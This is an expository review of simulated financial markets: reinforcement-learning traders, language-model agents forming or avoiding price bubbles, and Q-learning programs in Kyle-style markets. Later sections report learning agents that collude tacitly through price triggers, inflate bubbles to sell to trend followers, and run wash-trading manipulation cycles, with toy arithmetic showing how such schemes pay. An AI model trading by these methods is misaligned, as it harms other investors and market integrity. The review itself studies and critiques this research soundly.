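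This is good evidence that people in these experiments were neither fully rational nor all alike. It is weaker evidence that the method can predict behaviour in a new market, because the test data came from the same experiments as the data used for fitting. The two competing predictions also had no parameters fitted to people. Because each decision paid off in the same round, the experiments provide little evidence about planning, which depends on the discount factor and not on λ.

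Modellers can also reintroduce hand-written behaviour through the habit, q. With an even habit, the model did not reproduce people's preference for round numbers such as 15 and 25. Evans and Ganesh got a much better fit by building that preference into q, but they added it after seeing the data and left this version out of the comparison.

### One policy for different traders

Hashimoto, Takata and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence from Emergence*, applied shared-policy training to a limit order book. At each step, a randomly chosen trader submits an order with a size and a price. Traders differ in risk aversion, discount factor and how inaccurately they perceive fundamental value. The network receives these traits together with the trader's holdings, recent returns and volatility, and the orders in the book.

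The trained network behaved differently depending on the trader's traits. Risk-averse traders sold more when volatility rose, and better-informed traders earned more. Traders with high discount factors tended to wait for a good price, buying below the midpoint between the best bid and offer and selling above it. Impatient traders more often accepted a worse price to trade at once.

Hashimoto and colleagues calibrated the distribution of traits to one-minute data from the Japanese stock market, and then compared the results with other models:

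| Market | Excess kurtosis | Tail exponent | Decay of volatility correlation | Correlation of volume and volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 7.79 | 2.96 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Shared policy, varied traits | 8.65 | 2.99 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Shared policy, identical traits | 12.89 | 3.44 | 1.05 | 0.16 |
| Hand-written rules with switching, varied traits | 10.38 | 2.82 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Random orders | 1.19 | 3.79 | none reported | 0.04 |

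The decay exponent measures how quickly volatility clustering fades. When the time between price moves grows tenfold, the correlation between their sizes falls to 19% of its previous value if the exponent is 0.71, and to 12% if it is 0.92.

The learned policy with varied traits was the closest to the real data on an overall measure of distance, which the researchers had also used to calibrate all the models. They conclude that realistic prices need both learning and differences between traders, but the table supports this only weakly. They count a tail exponent of 2.82 as realistic and reject another model's 3.23. Cristelli and colleagues, however, give a range of 2 to 4 for real markets. By that standard, the traders with identical traits also pass the test for the tail exponent, and they miss the limit of 1 for the decay exponent by only 0.05. The hand-written traders, who switch between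 fundamental and trend-following forecasts, pass every test and come closer to the real decay of volatility than the learned policy does.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the traits one at a time, but they measured the traders' total discounted utility instead of the stylised facts. The experiment therefore doesn't establish which single trait produces fat tails or clustered volatility. The full model scored 1,017. Giving all traders the same risk aversion lowered this to 847, and giving them all the same discount factor lowered it to 862. Another test left the score almost unchanged at 1,010. Their table labels this test as risk aversion again, but it presumably concerns information.

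Part of the drop for the discount factor may be arithmetic. An endless stream of 1 per period is worth 10 to a trader with a factor of 0.90 and 50 to one with 0.98, an average of 30. If both have the average factor, 0.94, the stream is worth only about 17 to each, even if nobody changes their behaviour. Hiding the discount factor from the network avoids this problem because the traders keep their different factors. The score then fell to 607, the largest drop of all, which suggests that the network uses the discount factor. But the score might also have fallen because the network lost an input it had relied on.

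### What the modeller still decides

| Model | Chosen by the modeller | Fitted to data | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Fe market | The 12 facts, straight-line forecasts, formula for orders, speed of revision | Nothing | Conditions and forecasting formulas |
| Evans and Ganesh | Reward, observations, habits | Mean and spread of λ | Probability of each action |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Reward, observations, types of trait | Distribution of the traits | Size and price of each order |

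When traders learn their own rules, the modeller's assumptions move from the rules into the reward, where they are harder to notice. Hashimoto and colleagues reward traders for gains and subtract a penalty for risk. They also penalise a trader when the order book is thin or lopsided, and when the price has stayed on one side of fundamental value for a long time, though real traders face no such penalty. When the simulated price then follows fundamental value, Hashimoto and colleagues interpret this as a norm that the traders learned together, but the reward already penalised long departures from that value. They did not report what happens without the penalty, and traders rewarded for profit alone may learn different behaviour, including manipulation and collusion.

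## Language models in experimental asset markets

Economists study bubbles in two kinds of laboratory market. In one, people forecast a price and a computer trades for them. In the other, they buy and sell shares themselves. Researchers have repeated both experiments with language models in place of people, with seemingly contradictory results. The price stays at fundamental value in some of these markets but climbs to about 15 times that value in others.

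### Forecasts that nearly confirm themselves

Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2008), in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments*, ran the first kind of market with groups of six people for 50 periods. Each participant advised an imaginary pension fund, which bought more shares the higher the participant's forecast. A bank account paid 5% interest per period and a share paid an average dividend of 3, so fundamental value was 3 / 0.05 = 60. The computer set the price with the equation from the Brock–Hommes model, but used people's forecasts instead of hand-written rules:

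price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

Participants knew the interest rate and the dividend but not this equation. They saw past prices and their own results, but not one another's forecasts. They also had to forecast prices two periods ahead, so when they forecast the price for period 10, the latest price they had seen was from period 8.

A forecast earned up to 1,300 points. The reward fell with the square of the error and reached zero at an error of 7. If all six participants always forecast 70, the price is (70 + 3) / 1.05 = 69.52, so each is wrong by only 0.48 and earns 1,294 points. The only constant forecast that would be exactly right if everyone made it is 60. But if only one participant switches to 60, the price is 67.94, so that participant misses by almost 8 and earns nothing, while the other five still earn 1,187 points each.

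Pricing errors last a long time even if nobody follows a trend. If everyone forecasts the last price they saw, the gap between price and value shrinks by just under 5% per period and takes about 14 periods to halve. Trend following can make the gap grow. Suppose the price has risen from its value of 60 to 64, and everyone forecasts the last price plus 130% of the last change, like the strong trend followers in Anufriev and Hommes's model. The next three prices are 68.76, 74.24 and 80.34, and each rise is larger than the one before. If everyone adds only 40% of the last change, the next price is 65.33, and after one more small rise the price drifts back towards 60.

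In *Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments* (Bao, Hennequin and colleagues, 2019), bubbles appeared in five of the six groups. Prices reached up to 15 times fundamental value and reversed only when forecasts hit 1,000, a ceiling that participants discovered by trying to exceed it. This ceiling limited the price to (1,000 + 3) / 1.05, or about 955. The members of a group mostly settled on the same trend-following strategy, although they could coordinate only through the price.

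Rational expectations allow one kind of bubble, in which the gap between price and value grows at the interest rate, 5% per period, because everybody expects it to. At that rate a gap of 10 would take 92 periods to reach 900, but the bubbles in the experiment peaked after about 16. Hüsler, Sornette and Hommes (2012), in *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments*, reanalysed three of the groups and found that the growth rate itself increased as the price rose. One of those bubbles stalled for a while, apparently because a participant had misplaced a decimal point.

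Bao and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of 21 to 32 people. Six of their seven markets had large bubbles, which formed even faster than in the small groups. In the Lux–Marchesi model, a larger population calms the market because random changes of mind average out. In these experiments, most participants were following the same trend, so their errors did not average out.

### Fifteen models in the same market

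In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) replaced the six people with six copies of a language model. They tested 15 models, from small ones that anyone can download to commercial models from OpenAI and Google. The instructions were almost the same as in 2008, except that the agent had to write a justification before each forecast. Every prompt contained all past prices and the agent's past forecasts, but the agent could reread only its last two full answers, including the justifications.

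Saxena and colleagues count a bubble when the price stays above 300, five times fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row. Defining a bubble as an average price above twice fundamental value gave almost the same classification of runs. They call a forecaster biased if a regression of prices on its forecasts shows a systematic error. The highest price in the table is averaged over all runs, including those without a bubble.

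| Forecasters | Runs with a bubble | Highest price | Periods to reach the peak | Periods for the price to halve | Biased forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 | 69% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 | 83% |
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 75% |
| o3 | 100% | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 | 40% |
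| Seven others, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 61 to 95 | – | – | 79% to 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 61 | – | – | 25% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0% | 60 | – | – | 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 60 | – | – | 0% |

Only the last three models behaved roughly as rational expectations predict, and Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 every time. The group of seven avoided bubbles but did not forecast well. Of the models that formed bubbles, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B came closest to people in the size and frequency of its bubbles, but its bubbles inflated in less than half the time people's did and took longer to collapse. OLMO-Think's average peak was nearly the highest price the ceiling allows, so the experiment can't show how high its bubbles would have gone without it.

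Most of the bubbles grew significantly faster than the 5% per period of a rational bubble, but only 17% of o3's did. The test probably had too few periods to detect faster growth in the other o3 bubbles, so the result does not show that they were rational. At 5% per period, the gap between price and fundamental value would grow by less than half in eight periods, whereas o3's prices climbed to around 810 in that time.

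Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles come from models of middling ability that extrapolate aggressively. They measured ability by scores on mathematics and science tests. To measure aggressiveness, they showed every model the same price history, which ended with 60.47, 63.49 and 67.47, and asked for the price two periods later. A fundamental trader would answer 60. Adding the last change twice gives 75.43, and repeating the last percentage rise twice gives 76.19. Weak models extrapolated too cautiously to start a bubble, and the strongest worked out the value of 60 and kept to it. The explanation is plausible, but they fitted it to the same 15 models that it explains.

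An experiment on Qwen3-14B, which can be set to answer without writing out its reasoning first, gives stronger evidence. Bubbles formed in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 with it off. When Saxena and colleagues left reasoning off but told the agents to think step by step and look for accelerating trends, bubbles returned in 52% of runs. More reasoning can therefore make a market less stable, at least in a model that doesn't go on to calculate the fundamental value. Memory mattered much less. Qwen3-14B formed bubbles in 56 of 58 runs that tested three levels of randomness in its output and let the agents reread none, two or four of their earlier answers.

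### Six different models in one market

When all the agents in a market used the same model, either every run had a bubble or none did, except with Qwen3-32B. Saxena and colleagues then built a market from six different models: two that always formed bubbles (Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think), two that made biased forecasts without bubbles, and two that stayed at or near 60 (GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash). They ran it 50 times, changing only the random seed.

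About half the runs had a bubble. The turbulence came mostly in the first 25 periods in 30% of all runs, came after a fairly calm first half in 12%, and lasted throughout in 10%. Another 30% stayed calm, and the remaining 18% were unsettled but had no bubble. The market remained unpredictable when the models' output was made less random, with bubbles in 11 of 20 runs at the lowest randomness setting.

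The two bubble-prone agents could not have pushed prices this high alone. If the steady models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash, had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have gone much above 650, even with the other four agents forecasting the ceiling. Actual prices went well above 650, so the steady models must have changed their forecasts.

Saxena and colleagues put one GPT-5 Mini agent and one Gemini-3-Flash agent among five Qwen3-14B agents. Both first forecast a price of 60 and then turned to trend following, as traders do in models where they switch between forecasting rules. The change made sense because a forecast of 60 earns nothing once the price passes 67. GPT-5 Mini first combined fundamental value with the trend and then dropped fundamental value. Gemini-3-Flash estimated what the other agents would forecast and used that to predict the price, a form of level-k reasoning.

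| Sixth agent | Its average points per period | Periods to reach the peak | Periods for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | not reported | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Gemini-3-Flash earned more than GPT-5 Mini and more than the Qwen agents around it, which averaged 387.9 points, but far less than the 1,300 points of a perfect forecaster. Saxena and colleagues conclude that Gemini-3-Flash's success made the market more volatile, while GPT-5 Mini calmed it. The evidence is clearer for GPT-5 Mini, which slowed the rise by almost three periods. Gemini-3-Flash mainly made the collapse quicker and hardly changed the speed of the rise. Each agent also supplied a sixth of the average forecast, which gave it far more influence than one adviser would have in a large market.

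### Did the models recognise the experiment?

The 2008 experiment is well known, so a model's training data may include descriptions of it. Saxena and colleagues searched the agents' justifications for words that would suggest this, such as the names of the original researchers. They also showed each model the instructions five times and asked which experiment they came from, what its results were and how large the bubbles were.

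Four models (o3, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1) identified the experiment and its main result, and Gemini-2.5-Flash identified only the result. None gave the correct height of the bubbles, which was close to 1,000. Their answers were mostly between 100 and 300. Gemini-3-Flash also sometimes cited the price equation in its justifications, although nobody had given it the equation.

Saxena and colleagues argue that memorised results do not drive their findings, because no model copied the human price path. The argument is convincing for Qwen3-14B, which showed no sign of knowing the experiment and still came close to human behaviour. It is less convincing for the steady models, because all three that matched rational expectations showed some recognition of the experiment, and knowing the equation is an advantage the human participants lacked. But o3 also recognised the experiment and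 still formed a bubble every time, and dividing 3 by 0.05 takes no special knowledge.

### Markets in which people trade shares

A forecaster in these markets can't lose money. The older design, from *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988), gives people cash and shares and lets them trade in a double auction. *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*, by Porter and Smith, describes a version in which a share pays an average dividend of 24 cents in each of 15 periods and is then worthless. Its value therefore starts at $3.60 and falls by 24 cents per period, and the experimenters announce this value before every period.

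A share is worth 24 cents in the last period, 48 cents in the period before, and so on back to $3.60 in the first. Traders who reason back from the end should therefore never pay much more than this fundamental value. Yet 14 of 22 experiments produced a bubble followed by a crash. With inexperienced traders, prices typically reached two to three times fundamental value, and each share changed hands five or six times. The traders' own forecasts lagged behind prices and missed the turning points. The number of bids minus the number of offers in one period predicted the next price change better than those forecasts did.

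Groups that had been through the experiment twice traded close to fundamental value. Informing some of the traders did not have the same effect. When three graduate students who had read the 1988 paper traded against newcomers, they could not counter the buying, and by period 11 they had sold every share they could, including borrowed ones. Business executives and professional dealers did no better than students their first time. Bao and colleagues also mention a classroom version in which markets of 244 to 310 people all had bubbles.

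### A share that is always worth 14

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, had language models trade a simpler share whose fundamental value never changes. The share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 per period with equal probability, cash earns 5% per period, and the experimenters buy back every share for 14 at the end. The fundamental value is the expected dividend divided by the interest rate, or 0.7 / 0.05 = 14. Twenty copies of one model each start with 100 in cash and four shares, and trade for 20 periods after three practice rounds. In each period they submit their orders at the same time, and a program picks the price at which the most shares change hands. Agents can't borrow money or sell shares they don't have.

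The prompt describes each agent as a rational profit-maximiser and gives the share's value as exactly 14 at all times. It also includes the last three periods of trading and the agent's own notes from the previous round. The agents could plan to the end of the market because they knew when it would close and what they would receive for each share. An agent that buys at 20 and keeps the share receives an average dividend of 0.7 per period, when its cash would have earned 1.0, and loses another 6 at the close. Buying at 20 therefore makes sense only if the agent can resell the share for more.

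Averaged over all 14 models, the price rose above 14 in the early rounds, peaked and came back down, as it does in human markets. Individual models differed widely, however. With Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, the price was typically about 11 away from fundamental value. With the newer Llama 3.3 70B, which is the same size, it was within about 0.2. The gap was about 7 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.5 with its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Ouyang and Sui suggest that changes in architecture and in training to follow instructions could explain such differences, but they did not test this.

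They also report that the agents share two biases with human investors, one of which is extrapolation. With all their controls, a price rise of 1% in the latest period was associated with a forecast about 0.4% higher for ten periods ahead, while a rise three periods earlier had almost no effect. Ouyang and Sui interpret this as a memory that favours recent events, but the prompt showed only three periods of prices, so the design may have caused some of the fading. They also call the long-range forecasts aggressive, which seems too strong, because a rise of 1% every period would add about 10% over ten periods.

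*Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports more direct evidence of extrapolation, from outside any simulated market. Language models given the past returns of individual stocks forecast that the trends would continue, although these returns tend to reverse.

The other bias is the disposition effect, the tendency to sell shares that have risen in price and keep those that have fallen. Agents were about four percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above their average purchase price. This is weak evidence of a bias, because Ouyang and Sui set the purchase price of the initial shares to 14. For an agent that had bought no other shares, a gain therefore meant that the price was above fundamental value, in which case selling is the correct decision.

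The agents acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. Those that expected higher prices bought, which pushed the price up. As in the 1988 experiments, an excess of bids over offers predicted the next price rise. One likely reason for the consistency is that the model writes its forecast shortly before its orders, so the forecast is part of the text it uses to produce them.

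Ouyang and Sui had another model score the agents' notes for 20 kinds of reasoning. When the price was above 14, the notes contained more reasoning about momentum and about buying an overpriced share to resell it. Some agents evidently bought shares they had identified as overpriced.

Changing every agent's instructions changed the price. Judging from Ouyang and Sui's figures, the average price was 16.96 with the normal prompt, 22.28 when the prompt encouraged agents to chase momentum and 15.44 when it discouraged them. They propose that regulators could require stabilising instructions of this kind. Their results give some reason for caution, because the prompt that brought the price closest to 14, at 14.09, encouraged loss aversion, a well-known bias. Regulators would find it hard to predict which instruction will calm a market, and they could not count on every trader using it.

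### Why the findings disagree

Earlier studies concluded that language models make markets calmer. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with 19 markets of people. The models traded the same share worth 14, in markets of 20 identical agents that lasted 30 periods, and generally stayed much closer to fundamental value than people did. Saxena and colleagues cite two more studies from 2025. Muntoni found that older models formed fewer bubbles than people, and Wang, Xu and Zhang found that recent reasoning models acted as fundamental traders.

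Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Saxena and colleagues reproduced the first of those results with their weaker models and the second with their strongest. Bubbles in their experiments came mostly from models in between, which the earlier studies had largely left out.

To compare language models with people, the next table gives the typical distance of the price from 14, calculated as the square root of each paper's mean squared error. The figure for people uses the average price of the 19 markets.

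| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | – |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | – | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 0.2 |

Even with Llama 3.1 70B, the worst case, prices deviated from fundamental value only about half as much as they did with human traders. The severe bubbles that Ouyang and Sui report are therefore consistent with the finding that language models are steadier than people in this kind of market.

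Market design also changes the results. GPT-4o Mini was among the worst models in the share market but never formed a bubble in the forecasting market, where its prices peaked at about 95 on average, or 1.6 times fundamental value. For other models the forecasting market is probably more dangerous, because forecasters have no budget. Share traders start with only 25 in cash per share, which limits how much they can buy at high prices, and they take a loss on any overpriced share they still hold at the end.

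None of this explains the rows for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both papers tested these models with the same share and the same number of agents, yet Ouyang and Sui found errors about six times as large. Their prompt stated the fundamental value, which should have kept the price closer to it. The gap could come from differences in the wording of the prompts or the number of periods, or from the small sample in Henning and colleagues, who ran only three markets per model. Until somebody varies these factors one at a time, a single result for a named model is weak evidence of how that model will trade under slightly different instructions.

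Markets that mix models are even harder to predict. Henning and colleagues ran three markets with four agents from each of their six models. Prices stayed near fundamental value in two, and the third had a clear bubble, though a smaller one than people produce. When Ouyang and Sui paired two models in equal numbers, mispricing often fell between the levels of the two models on their own. DeepSeek V3, which priced the share almost perfectly by itself, reduced GPT-4o Mini's errors in this way. In other pairs, mispricing was about as bad as with the more bubble-prone model alone. A steady model can thus restrain the others or join them in mispricing, and the same six models did both in different runs of the forecasting market. No people took part in these mixed markets, so the experiments can't show whether steady models would calm human buyers or run out of shares to sell, as the three graduate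 students did.

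## Self-taught speculators: from reacting to planning ahead

Unlike the language models in those markets, a reinforcement learner starts without habits and learns to trade from its own profits and losses alone. In simulations, such traders have learned to hold back their orders so that all of them earn more. Traders that can plan ahead have learned to push a price up and then sell to trend followers.

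### Informed traders, noise traders and a market maker

The main experiments build on a market that the economist Albert Kyle described in 1985. Informed traders know what an asset will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker sees only the total of all orders, sets one price and takes the other side. A large total probably includes informed buying, so the market maker raises the price:

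price = average value + λ × total orders

Here λ is the price impact of one share. Without noise traders, the total would reveal exactly what the informed traders know, and they would earn nothing.

Suppose there are two informed traders. The asset's value varies around its average with a standard deviation of $1, and the noise traders' total order varies around zero with a standard deviation of one share. If the value is v above average, a trader who orders x shares while the rival orders r expects a profit of

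x × [v − λ(x + r)],

which is highest at x = (v − λr) / 2λ. In a Nash equilibrium both order the same amount, so each orders v / 3λ.

The market maker wants the price to be the best estimate of the value. If each informed trader orders χ shares per dollar of v, this requires λ = 2χ / (4χ² + 1). Substituting this into χ = 1 / (3λ) gives 6χ² = 4χ² + 1, so χ² = 1/2. Each informed trader therefore orders 0.71 shares per dollar of v, and λ is about 47 cents per share.

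A cartel would choose the total order X that maximises its profit, X × (v − λX). With the same λ, X is v / 2λ, and each member orders 0.53 shares per dollar. The cartel's profit is then v² / 4λ, which is 9/8 of the combined Nash profit of 2v² / 9λ.

| Orders per dollar of value | Average profit per period |
|---|---|
| Both order 0.71 (Nash equilibrium) | 23.6 cents each |
| Both order 0.53 (cartel) | 26.5 cents each |
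| One orders 0.80, the other 0.53 | 29.8 cents and 19.9 cents |

A member of the cartel can gain 3.3 cents by raising its order to 0.80. If the rival then returned permanently to Nash orders, the cheater would lose 2.9 cents in every later period. Cheating is unprofitable only if the discount factor is above 9/17, or about 0.53, so traders who care only about the present period can't sustain a cartel this way.

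A cartel is less attractive than this in Kyle's market because the market maker adjusts its pricing once it learns that the traders are limiting their orders. Each member then orders 0.50, λ rises to 50 cents, and the cartel earns only 6% more than two competing traders would together.

The traders also can't see each other's orders, so they have to detect cheating from the price. A trader who cheats by raising its order from 0.53 to 0.80 when the value is $1 above average moves the price by 12.5 cents, while noise typically moves it by 47 cents. Halving the noise orders doesn't make cheating easier to detect, because the informed traders then have less noise to hide their orders and halve them too, the market maker doubles λ, and both price movements stay the same size.

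### Two routes to excess profit

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, change Kyle's market so that cheating can become visible. They add "information-insensitive" investors, who buy below the asset's average value and sell above it, whatever the latest news. These could be pension funds that hedge a risk, or private investors who trade on price patterns. The market maker also dislikes holding a large position. When information-insensitive investors dominate, they largely determine λ, which no longer rises as noise falls. A cheat's order then stands out in the price when there is little noise.

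Dou and colleagues replace the informed traders with Q-learning programs. A new asset trades in each period and expires at the end of it, like an option on its last day. Each program takes as input the asset's value, the previous asset's value and the previous price. It chooses an order, receives the profit and updates its Q-table. The programs can't communicate, and all use the same algorithm with the same settings. To explore, they choose some orders at random, with a probability that falls towards zero.

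Goldstein (2026) reports in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that profits ended up well above the competitive level when noise was low or high, but not in between. The mechanisms differ between the low-noise and high-noise cases.

With low noise and many information-insensitive investors, the programs learned a price-trigger strategy. They place small orders as long as the price stays close to what small orders would produce. After good news, an unusually high price suggests that one of them bought too much, and they all trade aggressively for a while, which lowers everyone's profit. Noise can trigger this even when every program has kept its orders small. In the theoretical version, a threshold two standard deviations away would raise a false alarm in about 2% of periods. Dou and colleagues prove that rational traders can't sustain such a strategy when noise is high or information-insensitive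 investors are scarce.

With high noise, the programs place small orders because of a learning error that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. Suppose an aggressive order earns 1.0 on average, a cautious one earns 0.9, and a program's table has both values right. The learning rate is 0.1, and later periods don't matter. If the aggressive order then loses 2, its entry falls to 0.7 and the program switches to the cautious order. Q-learning corrects only the entry for the action taken, so the mistaken 0.7 stays in the table. If the aggressive order had instead earned 4, its entry would have risen to 1.3. The program would have kept placing aggressive orders, and their results would have brought the entry back towards 1.0.

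Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. Traders could correct the mistake by exploring, but their exploration fades out. The effect is strongest for aggressive orders because noise moves the price by the same amount for every share, so a larger order has a more variable profit. In the Kyle example, cheating on the cartel gains 3.3 cents on average. When the value is $1 above average, luck typically changes the profit on the cheat's order by 37.5 cents, more than ten times as much.

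Yang (2025), discussing *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asked how robust this preference for safe orders is and cited other research that also finds it. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo had studied Q-learners in the market maker's role.

A higher discount factor increased the excess profit from price triggers, as expected of a strategy that gives up money now to avoid punishment later, but it made little difference to over-pruning. Over-pruning depended mainly on the learning rate, which Dou and colleagues call the forgetting rate, because a program that forgets quickly bases each entry on a few recent results. The extra profit came mostly from information-insensitive investors when programs used price triggers, and mostly from noise traders when they over-pruned.

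Both routes made the market less liquid and its prices less informative. Dou and colleagues count a market as less liquid when a random order leaves the market maker with a larger position. Kyle's original market gives an idea of how much information a cartel could withhold. There, the price removes two-thirds of the uncertainty about the asset's value, measured by its variance, when two traders compete, and half when they form a full cartel.

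Dou and colleagues call both outcomes collusion. Their definition requires that profits exceed the competitive level and that a trader could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense, but it does not require punishment for deviating. Over-pruning meets this definition, although it results from the programs' wrong estimates of which orders are profitable. The usual way to check for punishment is to force one trader to deviate and see whether the others retaliate. The distinction matters in practice because a firm could disrupt an over-pruned market by deploying one better algorithm.

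Dou and colleagues reply that the speculators may choose not to improve their algorithms. When the speculators could learn a setting that controls how sophisticated their algorithms are, they often settled on less advanced algorithms, even though any one of them could have earned more by upgrading alone. If one upgraded, the others would have to follow, and profits would shrink for all. This only partly answers the objection, because the speculators made this choice by reinforcement learning too, and a firm's engineers can compare algorithms in ways that a Q-learner can't.

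### Inflating a bubble and selling it

An asset that expires after one period leaves little room for planning. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2026) presents a market in which today's orders affect tomorrow's price. The market has a few informed speculators, positive-feedback investors who buy after the price has risen, and arbitrageurs who trade against mispricing but can't trade enough to remove it.

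The idea that speculators can exploit trend followers is older. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) credits De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann with showing that rational speculators may amplify positive-feedback trading. It also derives a version of this result for learning agents that trade with an automated market maker, a program that sets prices by formula.

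A small example shows how the scheme makes money. Suppose a share is worth $100, and each share of net buying raises the price by $1. Speculators buy four shares and pay $104 each. In the next period, feedback investors buy 1.5 shares for every dollar of that rise, or six shares, while the speculators sell their four. Net buying is two shares, so the price rises to $106 and the speculators make $8. The price then falls back to $100, and the feedback investors lose $36.

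If the feedback investors bought only half a share per dollar of the rise, they would want two shares. The price would fall to $102 as the speculators sold, and they would lose $8. In this example the scheme is profitable only if feedback investors buy more than one share per dollar. Dou similarly finds that the speculators converge on destabilising strategies when feedback trading is strong.

The speculators begin by paying $104 for a share they know is worth $100, which makes sense only because of what other traders will do next. A program with a discount factor of zero would learn to avoid that purchase. A basic Q-learner with a high discount factor could in principle learn to make it, but only after happening to try the whole sequence often enough for the later profit to raise the value its table assigns to the first purchase. Goldstein calls this kind of learner "reactive". The speculators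 in the second study use "coupled" Q-learning, which adds a planning component so they can anticipate how their orders will affect later conditions.

Several speculators who try this together also face two problems that an ordinary cartel doesn't. Once the bubble is large, each one is tempted to abandon the plan, for example by selling before the others push the price down. And if one of them deviates so early that no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish it. Dou reports that the planning speculators still learned to coordinate, without communicating, through what he calls compounded price-trigger rules.

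Goldstein describes a typical episode. The asset's value rises, and the speculators buy until the price is well above the new value. They then sell until the price falls back to that value. The scheme also works in reverse, with the price falling too far. Neither reactive Q-learners nor non-colluding traders produced this pattern. Goldstein reports that prices became more volatile and more fragile but does not say by how much.

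This is the most direct evidence so far of how longer foresight affects a market, and it goes against the natural expectation that foresight prevents bubbles. In the laboratory share markets of Smith, Suchanek and Williams, no bubble could have formed if every trader had reasoned back from the last period. Here only the speculators look ahead, and they profit from other investors' short sight. The result therefore depends on strong feedback trading, arbitrageurs with limited means and few speculators. Goldstein compares two kinds of algorithm rather than two discount factors, so the comparison doesn't establish that raising a reactive Q-learner's discount factor would produce bubbles.

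### One institution and a square-root price rule

A speculator may not need partners. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) trained one large institution in a market with 20,000 small traders. The small traders are more likely to buy after the price has risen over five days, and after a rise of about 10%, 65% of them buy. A small neural network sets how much the institution buys and sells each day. Training tried many variants of the network and moved towards those that had earned the most after 2,000 trading days.

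The trained institution repeated a cycle of about 222 days. It bought for 26 days, then spent 38 days buying and selling at the same time (wash trading), which the model assumes pushes the price up. It then sold for 130 days and waited for 28. Over 20 runs it earned an average of 37.7%, or about 4% a year, and never made a loss. Its profit didn't depend on wash trading's effect on the price. When Zhou and colleagues removed that effect, the return was 39.7%, compared with 36.7% in a matching test that kept it.

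A simpler network whose only inputs were the current price and its own holdings learned much the same strategy, and its best run earned 50%. So an agent can behave as if it plans months ahead without forecasting anything while it trades, because training selected its trading rule based on results over 2,000 days.

The title's claim is about the price rule. Zhou and colleagues use a version of the square-root law with a constant of 0.008, so an order for 1% of normal daily volume moves the price by 0.008 × √0.01, or 0.08%. When they tried a straight-line rule with the same constant, under which that order would move the price by only 0.008%, the self-sustaining cycles disappeared.

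This supports "necessary" less than it seems to, because the test used simplified equations instead of the full simulation, and a larger constant would make the straight-line rule steeper. The paper is also inconsistent about how the straight-line rule affects a market made up only of small traders. Its abstract describes that market as unconditionally stable, but a later passage describes it as unstable when herding is moderate.

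Zhou and colleagues also report that the cycles do not depend on herding. When they removed the small traders' demand from the simplified equations, the price swings shrank only from 2.27% to 2.17%. But those equations had already scaled this demand down to less than 1% of the institution's, so removing it could have had little effect.

A square-root rule can also make manipulation profitable even when no other trader reacts. Suppose an order for one share moves the price by 1 cent and an order for 100 shares moves it by 10 cents. A trader who buys 100 shares one at a time pushes the price up by $1 and pays an average of about 50 cents above the starting price. Selling all 100 at once lowers the price by only 10 cents, so the trader sells at 90 cents above the starting price and makes about $40. The institution in the simulation sold slowly, so it did not use this method, but a modeller who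 uses such a rule needs to check who is losing the money the agent earns.

### Gains on paper

In *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025), overpricing can arise without trend followers or foresight. The paper models a repeated game between a market maker, which sets how strongly trades move the price, and a "taker", which decides how much to buy or sell. The two players represent the two sides of a whole market. Each tries to increase the value of its cash and shares at the current market price.

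Suppose the maker holds 60 shares, the taker holds 40, and the price is $100. The taker buys five shares at $101, and the trade moves the market price to $101. Neither side profits from the trade itself, because the shares are now worth what the taker paid for them. But the taker's original 40 shares have gained $40, and the maker's 60 have gained $60. Both sides benefit whenever the price rises, so both learn to make purchases move the price more than sales do.

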